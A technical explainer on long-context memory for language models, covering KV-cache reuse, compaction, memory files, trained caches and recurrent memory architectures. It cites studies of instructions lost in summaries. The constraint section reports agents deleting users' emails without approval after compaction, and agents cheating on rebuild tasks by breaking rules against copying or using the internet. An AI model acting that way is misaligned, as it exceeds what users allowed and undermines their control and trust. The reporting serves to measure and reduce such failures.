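A change early in a prompt makes every later cache entry unusable. Suppose a program puts the current time near the top of a 50,000-token prompt, and the prompts at 14:02 and 14:03 first differ at token 10. The server can reuse 9 entries but must recompute the other 49,991, even though almost all the text is the same. Those later entries depend on the old time, just as entries after a deleted span still depend on that span. If the time came at the end of the prompt, the server could reuse nearly all the entries. Fixed instructions and documents should therefore come first, and anything that changes between requests should come last.

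Exact reuse of a saved cache requires identical tokens, model weights, position settings and attention mask, and the cache must not have been rounded or trimmed since the model computed it (Kfir and Kfir, 2026, *KV-LTM*). Under these conditions, reuse is mathematically identical to reading the text again, though real hardware can still produce tiny numerical differences. A new version of the model makes all caches from the old one useless, so a system that saves caches should keep the text as well.

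### Spreading caches over memory and disk

The cache of Llama 3 70B takes 42 GB for 128,000 tokens, so a busy server can't keep every user's cache in GPU memory. *PolarKV* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service on Alibaba Cloud that spreads caches over the memory and disks of many machines. Conventional designs treat all the memory as one pool and all the disks as another, so moving a cache between them often means sending it over the network, which is slow and expensive in a cloud. PolarKV divides both pools into matching parts and keeps each part of the memory on the same virtual machine as the matching part of the disk, so most moves stay within one machine.

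A follow-up request can reuse its cache even if a different server handles it. If the cache is missing, the server recomputes it. In benchmarks and real deployments, PolarKV reduced the time to the first token by up to 80 percent, depending on how much of each prompt repeated an earlier one. After the first token, the model generates the rest of the answer at its usual speed.

### One cache per session

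Kfir and Kfir propose keeping caches for months as the long-term memory of a personal assistant. KV-LTM stores the text of every session together with its cache. When the user asks a question, the system works as follows:

1. It loads the cache of each saved session separately and appends the question.
2. The model answers from that session alone, quoting its evidence with the date, or declines to answer.
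3. A further model call combines the dated evidence into one answer.
4. If the answer depends on several sessions at once, the model reads the text of the most relevant ones together in a single prompt.

Kfir and Kfir have published only a design, cost estimates and a test plan, so nobody knows yet how accurate the answers would be. They estimate that at 30,000 tokens a day, a year of text takes about 49 MB, but its cache takes 1.44 TB with Llama 3.1 8B. A 512 GB disk would hold about 4.3 months of sessions with Llama, or 18 months with DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which uses latent attention.

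Loading also takes time. At 5 GB per second, 300 sessions of 2,000 tokens would take 16 seconds to load, and a full year would take almost five minutes for every question. A search could pick out a few sessions to load, but it might miss the right one.

A restored cache is still write-once. If Monday's session gives a blood pressure of 120 and Friday's corrects it to 125, Monday's cache still holds 120. The system gets both answers and has to choose by date. Kfir and Kfir rule out majority voting because an old value repeated in many sessions would outvote one correction.

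### Joining caches that were computed separately

A prompt often combines passages the model has already read in different orders or conversations. Their saved caches don't form a common prefix, so exact reuse covers only the first passage. If a program joins the caches, the second passage has the wrong position numbers, which the program can correct by rotating the keys. The second passage's entries also lack the information the model would have drawn from the first, which rotation can't add. Blocks encoded separately for exact deletion have the same problem.

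Kfir and Kfir describe several workarounds. CacheBlend joins separately computed caches and recomputes only a selected share of the entries. EPIC reuses a cached passage at any position. TurboRAG fine-tunes the model to work with changed positions and masks. All three can save much of the prefill time, but none guarantees the same result as reading the joined text, because at least some entries still come from a passage read in isolation. KV-LTM avoids the problem by going back to the text when sessions must be read together.

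### What happens during compaction

Compaction shortens the text itself by replacing the original messages with a summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that information the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model in later steps of the session.

Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes two kinds of compaction on its servers, both in beta. With the first, a developer's program can request a summary at any moment, keep the latest turns word for word, and let the conversation continue while the model writes the summary. With the second, the server compacts automatically when the input reaches a set length. To keep recent turns word for word, the program then has to pause after the summary and put them back.

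The automatic trigger must be at least 50,000 tokens, and in May 2026 the default was 150,000. Anthropic's *Compaction* gives the default instruction from that time, which is to write down anything that would help the model continue, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The instruction doesn't mention the user's rules. A developer can supply a different one, but it replaces the default completely, so it should cover progress as well as rules.

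OpenAI compacts a conversation when the input passes a threshold chosen by the developer or when the program requests it. The server returns an encrypted item, so a developer can't read it to check whether a rule has survived. Automatic compaction preserves tools that the developer added during the conversation, along with the latest settings for reasoning effort and output format, but after a requested compaction the program has to supply them again.

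### Clearing old tool results

Much of an agent's history is often file contents and search results that it no longer needs. Anthropic's servers can remove these without summarizing them. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, clearing starts by default once the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent tool uses. A short placeholder replaces each older result, but the request that produced it stays, so the model can see what it looked up and repeat the request if necessary. A repeated search may return something different, so developers can exempt particular tools from clearing.

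Clearing a result changes the middle of the prompt, so the cache after that point can't be reused. Suppose a prompt has 100,000 tokens, the first 5,000 never change, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. Ignoring new messages, an unchanged prompt costs as much as 10,000 tokens at full price. The table shows what happens when the server clears old results that begin right after the first 5,000 tokens.

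| Tokens cleared | Cost of the next request | Cost of each later request | Later requests needed to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 85,500 | 9,000 | 76 |
| 60,000 | 35,500 | 4,000 | 5 |

Frequent small clearings can therefore cost more than they save, so Anthropic lets developers set a minimum number of tokens to clear each time. Compaction also breaks the saved prefix, but it leaves much less text to process again.

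### Notes in files

With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model can create, read, update and delete files in a directory, which it checks before starting a task. The developer's application carries out these operations and controls where the files are stored. When a conversation approaches the threshold for clearing results, the model receives a warning so that it can save what it needs first. Users of Anthropic's own assistant can see what it has stored about them, sorted by topic, and edit or delete it.

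A model can't erase entries from its key-value cache or carry them over to the next session, but it can do both with notes in a file. If it changes "120" to "125" in the file, it will read only "125" in the next session, though the old entries remain in the current session's cache.

A later session is also limited to what the model wrote down. Kfir and Kfir report an experiment that kept the model and the search method the same and changed only the form of the stored conversations. On LongMemEval, the system answered 67.4 percent of the questions correctly with the original text and 45.4 percent with extracted notes.

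### How a constraint disappears

Summaries are especially likely to lose rules about how the model should work. In a test by Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, a long conversation about a software project mentioned that the client had vetoed Redis, a popular program for caching data, after an incident. The project was to use PostgreSQL instead. The veto was gone after three rounds of summarizing. Here is an invented example of how two rounds could be enough:

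| Stage | What the model can read about caching |
|---|---|
| Conversation | The client vetoed Redis after an incident, so we have to use PostgreSQL. |
| First summary | Caching runs on PostgreSQL. |
| Second summary | Caching works. Next step: make it faster. |

The first summary turns a rule into an accurate description that no longer shows PostgreSQL was a requirement. The next summary is likely to omit that description, since it reads as a technical detail about a finished part. When the model then looks for a faster cache, it may well suggest Redis. Neither summary contains a false statement, so checking them for errors would not reveal that the requirement was lost.

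A summary can also weaken a constraint without removing it. Kfir and Kfir cite an example in which the summary kept the instruction "use type hints" but dropped the word "everywhere".

### How much summaries lose

Zahn and Chana scattered 20 constraints through an 88-turn conversation and had Claude summarize it repeatedly, with more work between rounds. On average over five runs, 91 percent of the constraints survived the first round, 62 percent the second and 46 percent the third. The summaries also became shorter relative to the full history, from a ninth of its length to a thirty-first, so the test doesn't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of stronger compression.

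They also compressed 2,000 facts about drugs into about 3,000 characters, or 1.5 characters per fact. Claude then answered 8 of 20 questions correctly and said it didn't have the information for the other 12. This 40 percent score is doubtful, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 got nothing right in another of their experiments after much milder compression. But the missing answers show why a lost constraint is harder to notice than a lost fact, which people discover when they ask for it. Nobody asks about a constraint, so the model can return to its usual defaults without anyone noticing.

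In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary kept the instruction to wait in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those, compared with 28 of the 75 sessions in which the summary left it out. Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

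In the larger tests, summaries of 100,000-token histories kept only 17 percent of such constraints on average. Some of these histories joined more than 100 unrelated conversations, so the model had little reason to think that a rule from the first still applied. However, in tests with real requirements from software projects, no method kept more than 28.6 percent.

Stronger models lose less, though they differ widely. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs without copying the original, using the internet, or wrapping the original program in new code. On average, 0.92 of these three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. Part of this increase may reflect the mix of models, since those that compacted most often may also have dropped more rules.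 Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73, although the models were explicitly told to include lasting constraints.

These losses did not explain the cheating in the experiment, because the agents that broke the rules had started doing so before the first compaction. The losses also barely showed in the benchmark scores, which were about the same for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with compaction at 160,000 tokens as at 380,000. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation.

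Real coding sessions showed the same pattern. Of 269 user instructions, 81 percent survived the next compaction, far more than in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Many of the instructions described what to build, and summaries lost only 6 percent of those. Summaries lost 36 percent of the instructions about how to work and 37 percent of the instructions about what to leave alone.

### Keeping constraints out of the summary

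Changing when compaction happens doesn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues found that summaries of 10,000-token histories kept up to about 90 percent of constraints, because they were about as long as summaries of longer histories but had much less to cover. But a program that compacts earlier also compacts more often, and it can lose constraints each time.

A more reliable method is to store constraints separately and add them to every summary unchanged. Wang and colleagues had a model extract the constraints into a list, which preserved over 90 percent of them in all three main settings. Just telling the summarizing model to look for constraints helped less, and in long chats the model kept fewer than 40 percent of them. A developer who already knows the rules can put them in the system prompt, the fixed instructions a program sends with every request. In Salle and colleagues' tests,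 the program restored the system prompt after each compaction, but the rules were in the user's first message.

*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) sets different limits on what a summary may change for each type of information. A summary can discard past events, merge preferences, and reword a procedure if following it gives the same result, but it must preserve constraints without any loss.

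Saving the complete history to a file helps only if the model knows that it needs to look there. In Salle and colleagues' tests, this did not improve any model's results. Using a cheaper model to write summaries can also hurt performance. With summaries by Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4's score on reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before. Each setup had only a few tasks and two runs per task, so a developer should test the intended combination, preferably through several compactions and with a rule that the agent will later have a chance to break.

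### Training a shorter cache

Training can also produce a short cache directly, without a written summary. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, do this for a fixed body of text that many people will ask about, such as a collection of medical records. They leave the model's weights alone and treat the keys and values of a small cache $Z$ as the numbers to train. First, the model generates conversations about the text. Training then adjusts $Z$ so that the model predicts each next token $c_t$ of these conversations as it would with the full text $T$ in view:

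$$\min_Z\;\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\,p(\cdot\mid T,c_{<t})\;\|\;p(\cdot\mid Z,c_{<t})\,\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart the two predictions are. On several long-text benchmarks, the trained caches performed as well as the full text while using 38.6 times less memory. But every text needs its own training run, which is worthwhile only if there are enough questions about that text. If a record changes, nobody can find and edit the corresponding numbers in the cache.

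Another approach trains the model once to compress any prompt. In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023), Mu, Li and Goodman add a few special tokens after the prompt and change the attention mask so that later tokens can attend to these but not to the prompt. The model therefore has to learn to store what matters about the prompt in the special tokens' key-value entries. This compressed prompts up to 26-fold without a new training run for each one, but the prompts were short instructions, not long histories.

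Another option is to train the weights themselves. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) compares this with repeated compaction. After three rounds, compaction had preserved 62 percent of knowledge such as coding conventions and 32 percent of facts about past events. Training preserved 94 and 78 percent, respectively, but removing one of those facts later would require changing the weights again.

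### Which one to use

| | Saved cache | Summary | Notes in files | Trained cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of making it | Only storage, once the model has read the text | One model call each time | Small writing steps during the work | A training run per text |
| Cost of using it | Loading a large file | Prefill on a short text | Prefill on the notes | Loading a small file |
| Correcting one fact | Recompute everything after it | Edit the text, if it is readable | Edit the file | Train again |
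| Fidelity | Exact | Loses more with each round | Limited to what the model wrote | Close to the full text in tests |
| Can a person inspect it? | Only through the original text | Yes, unless the provider encrypts it | Yes | No |

A saved cache is the best choice for documents and instructions that stay the same, since it loses nothing and requires no decisions about what matters. Facts that change belong in notes, where the model or a person can correct them. A summary is good enough for progress that the agent could reconstruct from its files, but it shouldn't hold the only copy of a rule or an exact number. The system should also keep the original text, which can be used to rebuild a cache, check a summary or look up a fact missing from the notes.

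## Training a model to pass memory from one segment to the next

Developers can also train a model to carry information forward as vectors, rather than as text in summaries and notes. Such a model processes a long text in segments, uses full attention only on recent text, and passes a limited memory to the next segment.

Suppose segment 1 of a patient's notes gives a blood pressure of 120, segment 2 is about meals and visitors, and segment 3 ends with a question about the blood pressure. The designs below differ in where they store the 120 and how they can lose it. Their memory sizes are all calculated for a model with 12 layers, token vectors of 1,024 numbers, eight heads per layer with keys and values of 128 numbers each, and segments of 2,048 tokens.

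### Saving and compressing old states

The simplest design, by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer-XL*, saves what each layer has computed:

1. The model processes segment 1 and saves every token's vector at every layer.
2. In segment 2, each layer computes keys and values from the saved vectors as well as the current ones.
3. The vectors of segment 2 then replace those of segment 1.

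This memory holds $12\times2{,}048\times1{,}024$ numbers, or about 25 million. Tokens in segment 3 can't attend to the 120, because its vectors are no longer in memory. Information about it can reach them only through a token in segment 2 that attended to it, as with stacked sliding windows. Information can travel at most one memory length per layer, or 24,576 tokens across the 12 layers.

Rae, Potapenko and colleagues (2019), in *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling*, compress the oldest vectors instead of dropping them. The model turns every $c$ neighbouring vectors into one and moves it to a second memory, which drops its own oldest entries when full. With $n_m$ ordinary and $n_{cm}$ compressed slots in each of $L$ layers, the maximum reach is

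$$R=L\,(n_m+c\,n_{cm})$$

At $c=3$, one compressed segment takes 682 slots per layer. Adding it raises the memory from 25 to 34 million numbers and doubles the reach. The 120 is then still in memory during segment 3, but it shares a slot with two neighbouring tokens and may be unreadable. On a collection of old books, the Compressive Transformer had a perplexity of 33.6, compared with 36.3 for Transformer-XL.

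### Memory tokens

Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev (2022), in *Recurrent Memory Transformer*, hand on a few special tokens instead of a vector for every position:

1. The model places the same $m$ memory tokens before and after the segment's text.
2. The text attends to the first group, which holds the memory from the previous segment.
3. The second group attends to the whole segment, and its final vectors become the memory for the next one.

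The model needs two groups of tokens because the causal mask prevents those at the start from attending to the text and prevents the text from attending to those at the end.

With 100 memory tokens, the model passes only 102,400 numbers to the next segment. On Wikipedia articles, a 16-layer model with 10 memory tokens reached a perplexity of 25.0. Transformer-XL reached 24.7 with 75 saved positions in each layer, or 1,200 vectors in total. Increasing the number of memory tokens from 5 to 50 helped little.

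The model must write the 120 into the memory tokens at the end of segment 1, then copy it into the new ones at the end of segment 2, although nothing in segment 2 requires it. Bulatov and colleagues saw attention patterns that copy old memory into new. In a copying test with 60 memory tokens, accuracy began to fall once the text was longer than 720 tokens. *CoMeT* (2026), a newer design of this kind, keeps separate global and temporary memory tokens in every layer.

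### A running matrix

Munkhdalai, Faruqui and Gopal (2024), in *Leave No Context Behind*, introduced Infini-attention, which gives each head a matrix $M$ and a vector $z$. After segment $s$, with keys $K$ and values $V$, the model adds the whole segment to them:

$$M_s=M_{s-1}+\sigma(K)^{\top}V,\qquad z_s=z_{s-1}+\sum_t\sigma(K_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ makes every component positive. In the next segment, the queries $Q$ read from the memory by

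$$A_{\text{mem}}=\frac{\sigma(Q)\,M_s}{\sigma(Q)\,z_s}$$

and a learned gate in each head mixes the result with ordinary attention to the current segment. The memory takes $128\times128+128$ numbers per head, or 1.6 million in all.

The reading of 120 enters the matrix after segment 1, and nothing removes it. But each head adds 2,048 more key-value pairs after every segment, and in a matrix of this size, about 128 random pairs are enough for the noise to equal the signal. The model therefore has to learn keys that separate the reading from almost everything else in the matrix.

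Munkhdalai and colleagues reported that Infini-attention had a perplexity of 9.65 on books, where lower is better, compared with 11.88 for Transformer-XL and 13.27 for a Recurrent Memory Transformer. They also reported that a model with a billion parameters found a number hidden in a text of a million tokens.

### What later tests found

Hugging Face's *A failed experiment* (2024) describes an attempt to add Infini-attention to Llama 3 8B. The model couldn't find a number hidden in an earlier segment. About 95 percent of the gates had stayed near 0.5 because the learning rate was too low to move them. The engineers raised the gates' learning rate and switched to a model with 200 million parameters. When the text had two segments, that model always found the number if it was in the second segment and never if it was in the first.

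The gates spread out only after the engineers stopped a standard training penalty from pulling them towards 0.5 and trained the model across 16 segments. The model then passed some tests, but Hugging Face judged the method unreliable and found that results got worse each time the model compressed its memory. The model had trained on only 1.5 billion tokens before those last tests, so longer training might have helped.

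Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Limits of Compressive Memory*, trained two models with 300 million parameters each, one with Infini-attention, and fine-tuned both to find a number hidden in a text. In texts of 16,384 tokens, the model with Infini-attention found the number 45 percent of the time when it was at the start, against 14 percent for the other model. Neither found it at any of the four later positions. One of these was next to the question, where a model needs no carried memory, so the memory can't be the only problem. The training texts also gave the model little practice at carrying memory between segments, since half of them had at most 418 tokens, less than half the length of a 1,024-token segment.

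Small differences in perplexity between these designs may come from training settings. In *MELODI*, Chen, Hutchins and colleagues (2024) lowered Transformer-XL's perplexity on books from 11.96 to 11.54 just by changing how the learning rate falls during training. Their own design rewrites a fixed-size short-term memory after every segment and appends compressed keys and values to a long-term one. It slightly outperformed a Memorizing Transformer that used eight times as much memory.

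### Tensor Cache: storing what the window drops

Swain, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Cache*, combine a sliding window with a matrix $A$ in each head. When a new token pushes the oldest pair out of the window, the model writes that pair, $(k,v)$, into the matrix:

$$A\leftarrow\lambda A+\eta\,(k\otimes v)$$

The product $k\otimes v$ is a matrix with every number in $k$ multiplied by every number in $v$. Each head learns its own decay $\lambda$ and writing strength $\eta$, both between 0 and 1. A query $q$ then reads

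$$qA=\sum_i\alpha_i\,(q\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

where $\alpha_i$ is what remains of pair $i$'s writing strength. A learned gate controls how much of this the model adds to the output of the window. The matrices take 1.6 million numbers in addition to the window.

With a window of 2,048 tokens, the 120 stays exact for about one more segment of text, then moves into the matrix, where each new write weakens it. At the default decay of 0.995, it loses half its strength after 138 writes. A slower decay would preserve it longer but also let more noise build up. In a test of a single 128 by 128 matrix with random keys, the error in the oldest value became as large as the value itself after about 144 writes without decay and 84 writes with decay.

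In the main recall test, a small model with a window of 12 tokens read a label and its value, then 24 to 48 filler tokens, and had to give the value. Tensor Cache was always right, as was a full cache with 3.6 to 6 times as much memory. Infini-attention got 40 percent right with 24 filler tokens and 12 percent with 48. However, the test was easy for a matrix memory because it had only 16 labels and each head's keys had 32 dimensions. The model could give every label a key at right angles to the others and so avoid noise.

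Swain and colleagues also trained models with 130 million parameters on web pages, using training texts of 1,024 tokens and a window of 512. The table shows the average prediction loss, where lower is better.

| Memory | 1,024 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 4.05 | 5.13 | 6.00 |
| Window only | 4.16 | 4.78 | 5.44 |
| Infini-attention | 4.14 | 4.57 | 5.42 |
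| Tensor Cache | 3.93 | 4.29 | 5.14 |

The full cache does badly on long texts because its model wasn't trained on such distances, so the window is the more informative comparison. At 32,768 tokens, Tensor Cache improves on the window, but Infini-attention hardly does. At 1,024 tokens, however, Tensor Cache's loss ranged from 3.28 to 4.81 depending on where in the text the test began, and the other methods had only one run each.

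The results also don't show that the improvement comes from writing only evicted pairs. During training, Tensor Cache writes every token into the matrix, including those still in the window. The Infini-attention it was compared with updates its matrix at every token, whereas the original updates it once per segment, and it also reads the matrix differently.

### Key-Value Means: a memory that can grow

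Goldstein, Singhal and Cheah (2026), in *Key-Value Means*, keep the memory as rows of keys and values, like an ordinary cache, but let many tokens share a row:

1. The latest two blocks of 256 tokens stay uncompressed in a window.
2. When a block leaves the window, the model compares each of its keys with the keys of the existing rows.
3. If the memory may grow, the tokens least similar to any row get rows of their own.
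4. The model merges every other token into the row with the most similar key. A learned gate sets how strongly the token counts.
5. The model rescales each row so that merging doesn't change its strength, then applies a single softmax to the rows and the window together.

The developer chooses whether and how the number of rows grows. In the example model, a fixed memory of 256 rows holds 6.3 million numbers. The growing version has $16\sqrt N$ rows after $N$ tokens, so at 32,768 tokens it has 2,896 rows, or 9 percent of a full cache.

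In the example, the 120 leaves the window early in segment 2. It stays distinct if it gets its own row and no later token is merged into that row. Otherwise, merging can blur it with other tokens.

Goldstein and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on texts of about 8,000 tokens and tested whether the models could find one hidden fact. RWKV-7 is a recurrent model with a fixed-size state.

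| Memory | Repeated filler, 32,000 tokens | Essay text, 8,000 | Essay text, 16,000 | Harder version, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 22% | 100% | 45% | 72% |
| Growing rows | 98% | 97% | 71% | 95% |
| 256 rows | 99% | 76% | 4% | 19% |
| RWKV-7 | 13% | 7% | 2% | 1% |

The fixed-size memory can handle repeated filler because identical sentences merge into the same few rows. In an essay, the content keeps changing, and the new material has to share rows with the hidden fact. The growing memory does much better, and it also outperforms full attention on inputs longer than those used in training. On a broader set of tasks with 4,000 tokens, however, full attention averaged 47 percent, the growing memory 39 percent and the fixed-size memory 33 percent.

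At 32,768 tokens, the fixed memory made the attention step for each generated token 30 times faster than full attention, and the growing memory made it 8 times faster. These timings leave out the rest of the model.

### Whether a carried fact can change

Now suppose segment 2 corrects the blood pressure to 125. The designs carry the correction into segment 3 in different ways.

| Design | What the memory holds in segment 3 | Can it replace the 120? |
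|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | The vectors of segment 2, including the 125 | No, it drops vectors by age |
| Compressive Transformer | The 125 in full and the 120 compressed | No |
| Recurrent Memory Transformer | Whatever the model wrote after segment 2 | Yes, if it has learned to |
| Infini-attention | The sum of both | No |
| Tensor Cache | Both, with the 120 weakened | No, decay weakens all old pairs |
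| Key-Value Means | A blend of both, or two rows | No, but the gate can favour the 125 |

Only the Recurrent Memory Transformer recomputes its whole memory for each segment, so it can write the 125 and leave out the 120. But Bulatov and colleagues' copying and retrieval tasks tested only whether the model keeps information, so they don't show how well it replaces old information with new. MELODI can rewrite its short-term memory in the same way, but it only adds entries to its long-term memory.

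If both readings, 120 and 125, have the same key, Infini-attention adds them to get 245 and divides by the two writes, which gives 122.5. An optional version uses the delta rule to subtract the old value first, leaving 125 in the matrix. However, the normalization term $z$ still counts both writes, so a query here divides 125 by two and returns 62.5. The two versions had almost the same perplexity on books.

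Key-Value Means tends to blend a correction with the original value, because it gives new rows to the tokens least like the existing rows. A second blood pressure reading, for example, probably resembles the row that holds the first. The rows also contain no position signal, so even if the two readings end up in separate rows, the model needs some other clue to identify the newer one.

### Learning what to keep

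The question in segment 3 shows that the 120 was worth keeping, but the model had to store it two segments earlier. Training must therefore trace the error back through both memories. If $m_s$ is the memory after segment $s$ and $\mathcal L_3$ the error in segment 3, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L_3}{\partial m_1}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L_3}{\partial m_2}\,\frac{\partial m_2}{\partial m_1}$$

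This is *backpropagation through time*. It needs intermediate results from every segment it crosses, which take up GPU memory or have to be recomputed.

Transformer-XL stops the gradient at the segment boundary. This works because the vectors it saves already represent their tokens, whereas a model with memory tokens or compressed slots has to learn what to store in them. In the Recurrent Memory Transformer, letting gradients flow through up to four earlier segments greatly improved language modelling, but with larger memories it also made training unstable or exhausted the GPU's memory. The model still learned short copying tasks when no gradient crossed a boundary.

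Rae and colleagues found a substitute that doesn't need long gradients. They trained the compression function $f$ so that attention gives nearly the same result on compressed vectors as on the originals:

$$\mathcal L=\big\lVert\,\mathrm{att}(h,\,m_{\text{old}})-\mathrm{att}(h,\,f(m_{\text{old}}))\,\big\rVert$$

Here $h$ stands for the current segment's vectors and $m_{\text{old}}$ for the ones about to be compressed. Training this way gave 0.973 bits per character on Wikipedia text, compared with 0.996 for backpropagation through time. Even plain averaging, which has no parameters to train, reached 0.982. But this training preserves only what the current segment attends to. If nothing in segment 2 concerns blood pressure, it does not penalize the model for losing the 120.

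A model can also learn from later errors what to write to a write-once cache. *dKV Forcing* (Li and Zhu, 2026) did this for a model that generates video in segments. It added a small set of weights used only when writing to the cache, and trained them on the errors of the segments that read it. When the same weights produced both the frames and the memory, the gradients for the two tasks partly opposed each other. After training on five-second clips, the model's four-minute videos scored 80.6 for quality, compared with 78.0 for a model whose gradients stopped at the cache. Scores varied by one to two points between training runs.

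### Why training in segments is slow

An ordinary Transformer processes all the tokens of a training text in parallel. A Recurrent Memory Transformer can't start a segment until it has finished the previous one, so a text of 32,768 tokens split into segments of 2,048 takes 16 passes in a row. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026) notes that this can make training slower than the number of tokens suggests.

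Recurrence at every token is slower still. According to *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026), general recurrent networks must process text one token at a time, and every layer adds to the delay. In the paper's experiments, recurrent models performed best with two to four layers, fewer than models without recurrence. Using fewer layers may recover some of the lost time.

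Additive memories avoid part of this problem because a model can compute a sum in any order. For a chunk of $C$ tokens, Tensor Cache makes all the writes at once:

$$A\leftarrow\lambda^{C}A+\eta\sum_{t=0}^{C-1}\lambda^{C-1-t}\,(k_t\otimes v_t)$$

The result is the same as writing the pairs one by one. With the delta rule, the match is only approximate, because each write depends on what earlier writes left in the matrix. Chunks of 32 tokens cut training time on the recall test from 1,145 to 82 seconds, and the model still answered every question correctly.

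One shortcut is to write only the chunk's average key and average value. Suppose a chunk contains a blood pressure of 120 and a pulse of 70, and their keys have length 1 and are at right angles. Ignoring $\eta$, the matrix then returns 47.5 for either key, because averaging loses which value belongs to which key. With this shortcut and chunks of 64 tokens, accuracy fell to 26.5 percent.

Tensor Cache is still slow to train, even with the exact method. In a separate comparison on the recall task, training took 798 seconds with 24 filler tokens and 1,410 seconds with 48, while a model with a full cache took about 7 seconds in both cases. *BCMT* (2026) keeps training fully parallel by summarizing earlier blocks with a fixed rule, so the model can't learn to update its memory in a way that suits the task.

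### One document or many sessions

These designs carry information within one continuous text. The Compressive Transformer and Tensor Cache start with a memory of zeros, so it holds nothing from an earlier conversation. Anokhin and colleagues carried the state from one training sequence to the next, but reset it at the boundaries between sections of the data.

A program could save the memory after one session and load it in the next. Infini-attention's 1.6 million numbers would take only about 3 MB at 16 bits each, far less than a saved KV cache. But the saved memory would work only with the same model weights, and nobody could look up or correct a fact in it. The model would also keep compressing new text into the same memory, and a model trained on texts of 32,768 tokens has not been trained to retain a patient's allergy through months of later notes.

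## Training layers that can overwrite what they stored

Some layers let a model give an old item less attention once a newer one arrives, while leaving the old item in the cache. Others let it change the memory itself. A developer has to build either kind into the model before or during training.

### Lowering the weight of old entries

In ordinary attention, a token's query determines how much that token draws from each earlier entry, but it doesn't affect what later tokens draw from them. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2024), in *Selective Attention Improves Transformer*, let a token reduce the attention that later tokens pay to an earlier one:

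$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}-F\right)V,\qquad F_{ij}=\sum_{l<i}S_{lj}$$

Here $S_{lj}$ is how strongly token $l$ masks an earlier token $j$, and $F_{ij}$ is the total masking of $j$ by all tokens before $i$. The method takes $S$ from the match scores of an existing attention head and sets negative scores to zero, so it adds no parameters.

In the earlier example with one query and two blood pressures, the old 120 scored 2 and the new 125 scored 3, so the old value supplied 27 percent of the average. If the token for 125 masks the 120 by subtracting 5 from its score, that score drops to −3 and the old value's share drops to about 0.2 percent.

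Leviathan and colleagues tested this on lists of assignments such as "y=7; x=1; x=3; z=5; x=?", where the answer is 3. Unlike an ordinary Transformer, a model with selective attention easily learned a general solution. In the trained model, each assignment masked the earlier ones to the same variable. On web text, models with selective attention predicted as well as ordinary models with about twice as many attention heads.

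Because $S$ is never negative, masking can only build up, so a program can permanently evict heavily masked entries. With texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens, this reduced the attention memory 5- to 8-fold at the same perplexity as the ordinary model. When training also rewarded masking, the reduction was 16- to 47-fold. But an entry masked by mistake can't regain its weight, and the mask still applies when a later question is about the earlier text.

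Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, give each attention head a forget gate $f_t$ between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the output is

$$o_i=\frac{\sum_{j\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_j+D_{ij})\,v_j}{\sum_{j\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_j+D_{ij})},\qquad D_{ij}=\sum_{l=j+1}^{i}\log f_l$$

If the gate is 0.99 at each of 100 tokens, an entry stored before them keeps 37 percent of its unnormalized weight. Unlike selective attention, a forget gate can't single out one obsolete reading. In the trained model, though, some heads attended almost only to nearby tokens and others to the whole context.

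Lin and colleagues trained models with 760 million parameters on texts of 16,384 tokens. The Forgetting Transformer predicted long texts better than an ordinary Transformer and did about as well as it on tasks with long inputs. It also found a hidden fact almost every time in texts within the training length, where one might expect a forget gate to hurt. Mamba-2 and DeltaNet, which have a fixed-size memory, did poorly on that test.

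Both methods change how the model reads its cache without changing the stored keys and values. The key-value pair for 120 stays the same, and the representation of any token that attended to it before the correction still contains information from it.

### Replacing a value in a fixed-size memory

A fixed-size memory has no separate entry for each token, so a new value has to go into the same numbers as the old ones. Plain linear attention adds each pair to a matrix and reads it with a query:

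$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_t k_t^{\top},\qquad o_t=S_t q_t$$

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, replaced this with a form of the delta rule, which dates from 1960:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

The layer first reads what the memory returns for the new key, then subtracts that from the new value and writes only the difference. How much of the difference it writes is set by $\beta_t$, a number usually between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token.

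Suppose each value is a single number and each key has two components. A memory that holds 12 under the key (1, 0) is then the row (12, 0). Now the value 18 arrives under the same key, with $\beta=1$.

| | Additive memory | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|
| Memory before | (12, 0) | (12, 0) |
| Amount written | 18 × (1, 0) | (18 − 12) × (1, 0) |
| Memory after | (30, 0) | (18, 0) |
| Value returned for (1, 0) | 30 | 18 |

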